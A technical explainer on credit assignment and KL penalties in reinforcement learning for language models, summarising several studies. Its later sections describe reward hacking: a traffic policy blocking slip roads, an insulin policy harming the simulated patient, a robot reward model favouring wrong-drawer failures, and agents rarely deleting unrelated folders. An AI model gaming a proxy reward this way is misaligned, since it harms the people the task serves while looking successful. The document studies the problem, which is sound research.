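In a simple example, a policy writes two tokens. The first is A or B, with probability 0.5 each. The second is C or D, and C has probability 0.6 after A and 0.4 after B. The reward is 1 if the second token is C and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't depend directly on the first token. The average reward is 0.5, which we use as the baseline.

We want the average gradient on A's logit. The slope of the written token's log-probability with respect to A's logit is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ when the policy writes A and $-0.5$ when it writes B.

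| Response | Probability | Reward minus baseline | Slope for the first token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C | 0.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.075 |
| A D | 0.2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.050 |
| B C | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.050 |
| B D | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.075 |

The products add up to 0.05. The general formula gives the same result. If $p$ is the probability of A, the gradient is

$$p(1-p)\,\big[\Pr(C \mid A) - \Pr(C \mid B)\big] = 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05.$$

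Training therefore reinforces A because A makes C more likely.

Meanwhile, it reinforces C more strongly. The gradient on C's logit is $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.12$ after A and also 0.12 after B. As C becomes common after both tokens, the gap between $\Pr(C \mid A)$ and $\Pr(C \mid B)$ closes, and the gradient on the first token shrinks. If C always followed both tokens, the gap and the gradient on A's logit would be zero, whatever $p$ was by then.

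By that stage the first token's probabilities have shifted. If we follow the average gradient in small steps with a separate logit for each choice, the probability of A reaches about 0.65 when the average reward is 0.83, and about 0.76 when it is 0.95. Nothing in the reward moves that probability back towards 0.5. By the second point, the gradient on A's logit has fallen to about 0.011, roughly a fifth of its starting value. A softmax probability never quite reaches 1, so in practice the gradient keeps shrinking without reaching zero.

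The policy could have earned full reward without this shift, if it had learned to write C after either first token before the probability of A moved from 0.5. The final probability of A therefore depends on what the policy learns first, as well as on the reward.

### Different intermediate tokens, same reward

The same reasoning applies to longer responses. Let $h$ be the intermediate text, and suppose the reward is 1 if the ending is good and 0 otherwise. Then

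$$J = \sum_h \pi(h)\,\Pr(\text{good ending} \mid h).$$

If the policy always produces a good ending, whatever it wrote before, every probability on the right is 1 and $J = \sum_h \pi(h) = 1$ for any distribution over intermediate texts. Ten intermediate tokens with two options each give 1,024 possible texts. A policy could write the same one every time, or all of them equally often, and still earn full reward. Some of these policies may write unsound reasoning and still give correct answers.

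*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that rewarding only the outcome makes all intermediate tokens "reward-equivalent", which is true in the sense that none of them earns a reward of its own. But they are fully interchangeable only when the policy can finish equally well from any of them. In the two-token example, A and B had different consequences until the policy learned to write C after both.

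Among policies with the same average reward, a KL penalty favours the one closest to the reference model. The policy that best balances reward against divergence has an exact formula. A reward model that takes the whole response as input also narrows the choice of policies, but only on features that affect its score.

### Causes, companions and random drift

A token may become more common during training because it helped to cause the reward. In the two-token example, A made C more likely, and in the baker problem, a correct product makes 26 more likely. Averaging over any number of responses does not remove this effect. A token that helps to cause the reward is not necessarily desirable, since a misleading but persuasive sentence can cause a high score from a reward model.

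A token that has no effect on reward can also become more common if it tends to follow a token that does. Suppose the policy writes an extra token, X or Y, between the first token and the last. It writes X 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B, and the choice has no effect on whether C follows. X correlates with reward, since responses containing X succeed 58% of the time and those containing Y 42%. The average gradient on X's logit is zero after A and after B. But if the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.76, the share of responses containing X rises from 50% to about 71%, even though the probability of X after each first token is unchanged.

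In a real network, companion tokens can also become more likely because the network computes its logits in all states from the same parameters. An update that raises a token's probability in one state may therefore raise it in similar states, including ones where the token has no effect on the reward.

The remaining cause is random drift. Suppose C now follows both A and B with probability 0.5, so that the first token doesn't matter and its average gradient is zero. In a batch of four responses, the two that begin with A might succeed and the two that begin with B might fail. The estimated gradient on A's logit is then 0.25, five times the real effect in the original example. The opposite pattern is equally likely and would give −0.25. Over many updates these errors partly cancel, but the policy still drifts because there is no difference in reward to correct it.

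Chen and colleagues studied this drift by assigning rewards by coin flip. They prove that each response's expected advantage under GRPO is then zero, but the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, still changes on average. For instance, if an update is equally likely to move a probability of 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.4, the average probability stays at 0.5, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in both cases. For a choice between two tokens, without clipping, their formula predicts that small random updates lower entropy on average if the likelier token has a probability below about 0.82 and raise it otherwise.

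They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, using groups of 16 responses and no KL penalty. They assigned rewards by coin flip, so the rewards contained no information about the responses. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

Details of the algorithm can give otherwise random drift a direction. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows that when half the rewards are wrong, the average gradient is zero while a token's probability stays within the clipping range, but outside that range it can push the probability back. The way the software samples tokens can also give drift a direction. The proof that a baseline is harmless assumes that responses come from exactly the probabilities in the gradient formula, and software that leaves out unlikely tokens when it generates text breaks this assumption. In *A Sign Law for Entropy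 Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026), this truncated sampling made entropy drift in a systematic direction in a model with 2 billion parameters, and the effect disappeared with exact sampling.

Accuracy can also change under uninformative rewards. When Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with coin-flip rewards and no clipping, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply around step 150 as the gradients exploded. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes similar gains in Qwen models to test problems leaking into their earlier training data. Chen and colleagues dispute that leakage is the whole explanation, but they also report signs of it in the models from which their Llama model was derived. Either way, an improvement after training is not enough to show that the reward taught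 the model anything.

### Experiments on credit assignment

In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) measured how quickly learning becomes harder as more tokens come before the reward. He trained a small two-layer transformer from scratch to reverse sequences made up of two symbols, and rewarded it only if the whole output was correct. Random guessing gets all the tokens right once in 128 attempts on average at length 7, and once in 1,024 at length 10. The experiment used eight responses per prompt, so at the start of training, fewer than 1% of the groups at length 10 would contain a correct response.

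The experiment compared PPO and GRPO with Kaddour's own method, TPO. TPO uses the rewards to calculate a target probability for each sampled response, then fits the policy to those targets. The table gives the percentage of sequences with at least one mistake after 2,000 training episodes, with each method trained on the same number of prompts.

| Method | 7 tokens | 8 tokens | 9 tokens | 10 tokens |
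|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| GRPO | 14.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 66.6 | 92.5 | over 95 | over 95 |
| PPO | 12.0 | 26.3 | 90.6 | over 95 |

Removing the KL penalty raised GRPO's error at 7 tokens from 14.5% to 66.6%, and beyond 8 tokens the policy learned almost nothing. The usual KL penalty measures divergence from a reference model, but there was none here, so this one measured divergence from the policy that generated the current batch. It kept the policy from moving too far while training reused the same responses several times. The result therefore provides little evidence about the benefits of staying near a reference model.

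The penalty also acted on prompts whose responses all got the same reward and so had zero advantage. In a run with 8 tokens and 32 responses per prompt, removing these prompts raised GRPO's final error from 6.3% to 29.7%. Kaddour's explanation is that they helped to anchor the policy after other prompts had moved it.

GRPO's gradient stayed large after its error had levelled off, whereas TPO's fell to nearly zero, so GRPO's policy kept changing without getting better on average. Every token counted towards an exact match, so this isn't direct evidence of drift in unchecked tokens. The error rates also depended heavily on settings. GRPO ended with an error of 4.3% when it used each batch once, 37.6% when it used each batch twice and 1.1% when it used each batch 16 times.

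Kaddour's tests on language models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters gave mixed results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, TPO and GRPO both reached about 85% to 87% accuracy. On a graph-colouring task, GRPO's score with one model stayed near zero for 300 steps, while TPO's reached about 0.96.

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with much longer responses, of up to 8,192 tokens. Its average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 13.30% before training, 30.30% after GRPO and 32.04% with their method, TEPO, which did slightly worse than GRPO on two of the benchmarks. Despite its name, TEPO averages the change in log-probability over the whole response and uses that average when updating every token. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish how different tokens affect performance.

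Adding a KL penalty to TEPO lowered accuracy to 26.25%, the opposite of its effect in Kaddour's experiment. Lin and colleagues suggest that staying close to the initial model made it harder to move towards the few actions that earned a reward. The two results may be compatible, because a penalty that limits each round of updates can stabilise a small model learning from scratch, while one that ties a pretrained model to its starting point can stop it from learning enough.

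PPO's value estimates should be better at telling tokens apart, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TPPO*. They stopped responses to mathematics problems at several points and had the policy finish each one many times. They then used the success rates to estimate how the chance of success had changed between those points. In one response, the policy correctly found that $\sin^2 x = 0$ but then wrongly claimed that $x = 0$ was the only solution. The measured chance of success fell by 0.992, but PPO's value estimate rose by 0.036. Across the responses they tested, the value estimate moved in the right direction 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, no better than a coin toss.

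Sampling noise would pull such a figure towards 50% even if the value estimates were good. Wang, Li and colleagues checked for this in a separate test with a fixed policy, keeping only changes that stood out from the noise. Standard value estimates still got the direction of change right only about 51% of the time. TPPO, which builds each estimate by adding up contributions from the tokens so far, reached 53.94%. In full training runs, it raised combined mathematics scores over PPO by 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Either small improvements in credit assignment greatly improve training, or TPPO also helps for some other reason.

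## How a few changed tokens can redirect a whole response

The two-token example had no KL penalty, so nothing pulled the first token's probability back once it had shifted. With a penalty, a single policy best balances reward against divergence from the reference model, and a formula gives its probability for every token. Tokens that don't affect the outcome keep the probabilities the reference model gave them. The probabilities of the few that do can change a lot, and everything the policy writes afterwards depends on those tokens.

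### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the reference model writes response $y$. The policy that maximises average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Researchers call this an exponential tilt of the reference model. A higher reward gives a response a larger factor, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for $R(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective:

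$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy. As *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) points out, maximising the objective therefore means minimising the divergence from $\pi^*$, which is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

With a right-or-wrong reward, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so correct responses stay in the same proportions. If one in 50 of the reference model's correct responses to the baker problem comes from two errors that cancel out, so will one in 50 of the optimal policy's, whatever $\beta$ is. These responses still become more common overall, because all correct responses do.

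### The formula for a single token

Let $s$ be the text so far, and let $Z(s)$ be the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the ways the reference model might complete it. The optimal policy's total probability for all responses that begin with $s$ is $\pi_0(s)\,Z(s)/Z$, a result that *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves for deterministic generation, where each token simply extends the text. Dividing the total for $s$ followed by token $a$ by the total for $s$ gives

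$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Z(sa)}{Z(s)}.$$

$Z(s)$ is the average of $Z(sa)$ over the reference model's next tokens. A token becomes more likely if its $Z(sa)$ is above that average and less likely if it is below. If the choice of token doesn't affect the expected value of $e^{R/\beta}$, every ratio $Z(sa)/Z(s)$ is 1 and no probability changes.

Suppose the reference model writes the correct product in the baker problem one time in three. It reaches the correct answer 90% of the time after a correct product and never after a wrong one. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

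| Text so far | Chance of success | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the product | 0.3 | 2.92 |
| After the right product | 0.9 | 6.75 |
| After a wrong product | 0 | 1.00 |

The optimal policy multiplies the probability of the right product by 6.75/2.92, or 2.31, raising it from 0.33 to 0.77. Alternative openings that all leave the chance of success at 0.3 keep their old probabilities, as do different phrasings of the answer that work equally well once the product is right.

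In the two-token example, setting $\beta$ so that the average reward is 0.95 gives A a probability of 0.59, compared with about 0.76 without a penalty. Even with $\beta$ close to zero, the probability of A under the formula never exceeds 0.6, which is A's share of the reference model's successful responses.

The formula averages $e^{R/\beta}$ rather than $R$, which matters when scores can take more than two values. With $\beta = 0.25$, a token that always leads to a score of 0.5 has $Z(sa) = 7.4$, while one that leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability has $Z(sa) = 27.8$. Both have the same average score, but the optimal policy favours the second by a factor of almost four.

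*W2S-AlignTree* (2025) derives the same result for a reward that arrives only at the end marker, with $\beta \log Z(s)$ as the value of the text so far. *PITA* (2025) adds that, when transitions are deterministic, this value has a simple form based on the reference model's completions. Each token's log ratio, $\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$, is the change in value it causes, divided by $\beta$. These changes add up over the response to $R - \beta \log Z$, so the final reward implies a number for every token, but the numbers depend on how the reference model would have continued. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) warns that a final verdict doesn't by itself determine how to divide reward among tokens.

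### Predicting which failures will grow

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, used the exponential tilt to predict what robot policies would learn. In their main experiments on opening a drawer, the policy made 75 decisions per attempt and received a score only at the last one. They sorted attempts into outcomes, such as success or opening the wrong drawer, and derived the new frequency of each outcome $c$:

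$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{M_c}{M}.$$

$M_c$ is the initial policy's average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over attempts with that outcome, and $M$ is the same average over all attempts. When $\beta$ is large (light optimisation), an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score exceeds the overall average. A type of failure can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than success.

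The robot had to open the middle drawer, and a reward model called Robometer scored camera images of each attempt. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures scored 0.61, while the average across all attempts was 0.32. Most of the other failures achieved little and scored low. If every attempt got the average score for its outcome, a $\beta$ of 0.5 would raise the success rate to about 30% and the wrong-drawer rate to about 23%.

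Training on Robometer's reward raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When Luo and colleagues instead rewarded the simulator's own measure of task completion, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Anyone who tracked only the success rate would have thought that training on Robometer was working. Robometer's accuracy also looked good. It ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

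The researchers made that prediction after training, so a second task, stacking a cube, is a better test. In this task the policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube took the place of stacking the right one, and the relevant comparison was between the scores of those two outcomes. Before training, the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. The rule held in all nine of the researchers' main studies, and they had made seven of the nine predictions in advance.

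The researchers also tested how well the formula predicted the size of the changes, using a restricted policy that could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. Across 26 settings, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. They set $\beta$ to match the reward gain reached in training, so the predictions were not made entirely in advance. When they trained all 252 million parameters of the robot's action generator, the formula was only a first approximation, because the policy could learn behaviour it had never shown before.

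In some of the restricted runs, wrong-drawer failures had the highest scores. Strong optimisation then favoured them over successes, and the success rate fell, as in ordinary overoptimisation. The same formula therefore covers both a visible decline and a failure that becomes more common while the success rate improves. However, these experiments tested the frequencies of whole outcomes, not the probabilities of individual actions.

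### What one changed token costs

Trainers can charge the KL penalty token by token because a response's divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t})}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

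The second step holds the text before position $t$ fixed and averages the log ratio over the policy's next token, which by definition gives the divergence at that position.

Each term compares the two models after the same preceding text. If training changes one early token and the policy fully agrees with the reference model from then on, all the later terms are zero, even when the rest of the response is nothing like what the reference model usually writes.

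If training raises one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 and shrinks the alternatives in proportion, the divergence is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.96 - 0.34 \approx 1.61 \text{ nats}.$$

Suppose training raises the probability of one path through a response from 1% under the reference model to 50%, and changes nothing else. Over a 500-token response, the KL divergence from the reference model averages about 0.003 nats per token. The average would be about the same if the response consisted of 500 two-way choices and training moved the probabilities in each from 0.50 to 0.54. The per-token average therefore can't show whether training made one large change or many slight ones.

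The penalty is also the same in both cases. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, it subtracts 0.08 points of reward, so the change increases the training objective if it raises the average score by more than that. Making the rare token certain would give a KL divergence of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, less than the 5.9 nats that Gao and colleagues' formula gives for picking the best of 1,000 responses.

### Where trained models differ from their reference models

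In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) compared two models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They gave both versions of each model the same text at each position and measured the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities. The divergence peaked within the first two positions and stayed small afterwards.

Those positions often held a recognisable opening. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, it was a full stop and two line breaks followed by "Okay", and reinforcement learning raised its probability from 0.14 to 0.65. For Qwen3-14B, it was "Alright" and a comma, and its probability rose from 0.04 to 0.58. These shifts require a KL divergence of at least 0.68 and 1.20 nats respectively, which is very little per token in responses thousands of tokens long.

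The researchers then supplied the two opening tokens to the untrained Olmo model and let it write the rest. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. The same intervention raised Qwen's accuracy from 72% to 87%. When they continued training with the opening already in place, accuracy improved little. Most of the gain in these runs therefore came from making an existing way of answering more likely.

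The word "Okay" has no mathematical content, but 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of Olmo's earlier training began with it. Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "Okay" with "chicken" throughout that stage's data and repeated the stage. When "Chicken" was the second token, the resulting model's accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. The released model's accuracy also depended on where "Okay" was inserted. It was 69% to 71% when the word was inserted at the first or second paragraph, but 23% to 30% at the third to sixth, which was worse than leaving it out.

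The trained models' openings changed much more than the exponential tilt would imply. With a right-or-wrong reward, the optimal policy can multiply a token's probability by at most the success rate with the token divided by the success rate without it. For Qwen's opening, the average accuracies give 87/72, or about 1.2, which would raise its probability from 0.04 to about 0.05. This estimate is rough because the ratio varies between problems, but the observed probability of 0.58 is much higher. A plausible reason is that the gradient keeps raising an opening's probability for as long as it does better than the alternatives, as happened with A in the two-token example.

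Other models need more changes to reproduce the gain. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared two versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained on verifiable answers with their base model, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence with a maximum of $\ln 2$. Divergence was near zero at over 98% of positions for one version, SimpleRL, and at over 83% for the other, which was trained by a method called DAPO with looser limits on its updates. On average, divergence was highest at the start of a response and rose slightly again towards the end, but individual responses had isolated peaks throughout.

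To test whether those positions mattered, the team let the base model write and substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models diverged strongly. They also did the reverse, putting the base model's tokens into the trained model's text. The table gives results on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and counts only substitutions that changed the token.

| Model writing most of the text | Source of the substitutes | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
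|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Many of the substituted tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, and the base model had usually ranked them highly already. At high-divergence positions, the trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

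Accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more substitutions, so these gains did not depend on a single token. The number of changes isn't always small in absolute terms, since DAPO's 280 substitutions make up a substantial amount of text. Olmo may have needed only two because its earlier training had already tied one opening to a complete style of reasoning. Supervised training on example solutions changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did, so fine-tuning doesn't always produce sparse changes.

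### Preferences that show early

The preference data used to train reward models may help to explain why change concentrates near the start of a response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the ends of the responses in three preference datasets and trained reward models on what remained. With one dataset, accuracy on a standard test was 75.9% for full responses, 76.4% for the first 40% of each response and 69.9% for the first quarter. Keeping the first half raised accuracy from 66.0% to 72.2% with another dataset and lowered it slightly, from 73.9% to 73.3%, with the third.

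Despite these totals, accuracy fell sharply in some categories. With the first dataset, keeping 40% raised accuracy on reasoning from 70% to 81% but lowered it on ordinary chat from 81% to 70%. The first half of a response is often enough to predict which response the raters preferred, but the second half may still matter to users.

Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a policy trained by DPO, whose KL divergence from the reference model was highest at the first tokens and fell over the course of the response. They then generated only the opening with the DPO policy and the rest with the reference model, which gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than blending the two models' probabilities throughout.

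The researchers describe this as a limitation, because training may improve the opening without improving the full answer. A reward model that relies mostly on the opening would also be poor at detecting mistakes near the end. However, DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so this experiment is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning on a final score.

### Long tasks and the states an agent reaches

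In long tasks, small changes to many actions can also add up, because each action affects the situations that follow. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies this with a definition of reward hacking based on correlation. A proxy reward is "$r$-correlated" if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak but is still higher than the base policy's is overoptimised but doesn't count as a reward hack.

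In one traffic simulation, a few automated cars influence the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But a policy trained to maximise average speed blocked the slip roads, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars waiting to join stood still.

The usual KL penalty compares action distributions, the probabilities of each action in a given state. Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

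$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. A policy's average reward is the sum of $\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$ over all states and actions.

A small change in action probabilities can greatly change how much time an agent spends in each state, as a simplified example from Laidlaw and colleagues' proofs shows. An agent starts in a good state and, at each step, has a 1% chance of taking an action that leads permanently to a bad one. Training raises this chance to 2%. The KL divergence between the action distributions is only 0.004 nats per step in the good state, but with $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted share of time spent there falls from 50% to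 34%. If the harmful action is rarer and the horizon longer, the divergence per step approaches zero while the share still falls from a half to a third. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties on action distributions fail to guarantee an improvement in true reward across all environments.

They do obtain a guarantee with a different divergence between occupancy measures, $\chi^2$ (chi-squared), which is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}} - 1$ over what the new policy visits. Let $\Delta$ be the gain in true reward over the base policy and $\tilde\Delta$ the gain in proxy reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then, provided the new policy visits nothing that the base policy never visits,

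$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}\Big).$$

The square root limits how much of the proxy gain could be spurious. After scaling, the part of the proxy uncorrelated with the true reward has variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy. A new policy can raise this part's average by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, a $\chi^2$ of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.19. At a $\chi^2$ of 4, the bound is −0.25, which no longer rules out a loss. In some environments the bound can never rise above zero, even though some policies would improve both rewards.

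$\chi^2$ grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy does things the base policy rarely did. Raising one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 gives a $\chi^2$ of about 24, compared with 1.61 nats of KL divergence. But $\chi^2$ doesn't show where in a response the change occurred, since moving each of 500 two-way choices from 0.50 to 0.54 gives about 23.

The researchers tested these penalties in simulated traffic, pandemic control and insulin dosing. They also tested them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model is trained against a learned reward, and used a larger reward model to supply the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty weight (higher is better). Developers who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the weight some other way.

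| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, action distribution | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| $\chi^2$, action distribution | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| $\chi^2$, state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
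| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

In the glucose task, the true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin than the base policy each time, until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range. Penalising divergence from the base policy's action distributions left the true reward no better than the base policy's. Penalising divergence from its occupancy measure brought the true reward close to the result of training on it directly. KL and $\chi^2$ gave similar results when applied to occupancy measures, so most of the improvement came from comparing occupancy rather than from the choice of divergence.

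The RLHF results support using a penalty, but they are weak evidence that $\chi^2$ works better than KL, because the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. There are no separate occupancy results because, in single-turn chat, comparing occupancy is equivalent to comparing token probabilities. Each state is the prompt plus the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it, so the token probabilities determine how often the policy reaches it.

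Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Whether they do depends largely on how the state is defined. If the state is the whole transcript, including everything the tools returned, the tools' probabilities cancel out of the ratio between two policies, and the KL divergence still adds up token by token. If the state is the condition of the agent's files or accounts, the comparisons differ, because many different transcripts can leave a machine in the same condition.

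Suppose a reference agent deletes someone's unrelated folder in one attempt in 10,000, and training raises that rate to one in ten. The KL divergence of the trained agent from the reference can be as small as 0.60 nats, or about 0.00001 nats per token over an episode of 48,000 tokens. The $\chi^2$ divergence between the two agents' distributions over whether the folder survives is about 100.

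## When a KL penalty fails to limit reward hacking

A policy can make a rare behaviour far more common while adding little KL divergence. If that behaviour earns a very large proxy reward, even a small increase in its frequency can greatly raise the average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that for some reward distributions, a policy can reach any average proxy reward at any positive KL divergence, however small. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identified a weakness in the reference model. A model that imitates people has to give some probability to things people would never do, and training can raise that probability with little increase in KL divergence.

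### Rewards with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as

$$U = V + X,$$

where $V$ is the true reward, which they call utility, and $X$ is the error. All three vary from one response to the next, so each has a distribution over the responses that the reference model writes.

The distribution of a reward $U$ is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{at}\Pr(U > t)$ grows without limit for every positive $a$. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. If $\Pr(U > t) = 1/t^2$ for $t \ge 1$, the distribution is heavy-tailed, and one response in a million has a reward above 1,000.

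The central theorem is that for any heavy-tailed distribution $Q$ with a finite mean, any target $M$ and any positive $\epsilon$, there is a distribution $P$ with a mean above $M$ and a KL divergence from $Q$ below $\epsilon$. To prove it, we take $Q$ to have mean zero and pick a high threshold $t$. We scale all the probabilities above $t$ by one factor so that they add up to $c/t$, and shrink those below $t$ in proportion. This moves nearly $c/t$ of probability from below the threshold to above it. The average value above $t$ exceeds the average value below it by more than $t$, so the mean rises by at least about $c$.

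The KL divergence of the new distribution is

$$\Big(1-\frac{c}{t}\Big)\log\frac{1-c/t}{1-\Pr(U>t)} \;+\; \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}.$$

The first term goes to zero as $t$ grows, because both probabilities in it approach 1. For $t$ above $c$, the second term is at most $(c/t)\log\big(1/\Pr(U>t)\big)$. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the second term goes to zero too. The KL penalty therefore vanishes while the mean still rises by at least $c$, and $c$ can be any number.

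If $\Pr(U > t) = 1/t^2$, the average reward is 2, and the average among responses with reward above $t$ is $2t$. Suppose a new policy raises the probability of such responses from $1/t^2$ to $1/t$. They now contribute $2t \times 1/t = 2$ to the average, and the KL divergence is about $(\ln t - 1)/t$.

| Threshold $t$ | Reference model exceeds it | New policy exceeds it | Added average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
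|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | once in a million responses | once in 1,000 | about 2 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | once in a trillion | once in a million | about 2 | 0.000013 |

The second policy gains as much reward as the first with about 1/460 of the divergence. Larger gains also require little divergence. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, raising the tail's probability to 100 in a million would add about 200 to the average reward, with a divergence of 0.0017 nats.

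The same approach doesn't work with an exponential tail, $\Pr(U > t) = e^{-t}$. For any high threshold $t$, raising this probability to $1/t$ adds about 1 to the average reward, but it requires a KL divergence of about 1 nat because responses above the threshold are so much rarer. With a KL divergence of 0.006 nats, the average reward can increase by at most about 0.11.

### From rewards to a language model's tokens

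The theorem concerns distributions of numbers, while a language model assigns probabilities to tokens. Kwa and colleagues connect the two using two properties of the token-by-token decision process. Its transitions are deterministic, and the return (the total reward for an attempt) depends only on the final state, which is the finished response.

In this process, the reweighting multiplies the probability of each response by one factor if its reward is above $t$ and by another if it is below. Responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the original and reweighted distributions is the same for responses as for rewards. A policy can reproduce the reweighted distribution of responses exactly by giving each token the probability that this distribution implies, given the text before it. The policy's divergences at the individual tokens add up to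 the same small total.

With heavy-tailed rewards, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty doesn't apply, because its normalising constant $Z$, the reference model's average of $e^{R/\beta}$, is infinite for every $\beta$. Increasing the penalty doesn't help, since there is always another policy with a higher penalised score.

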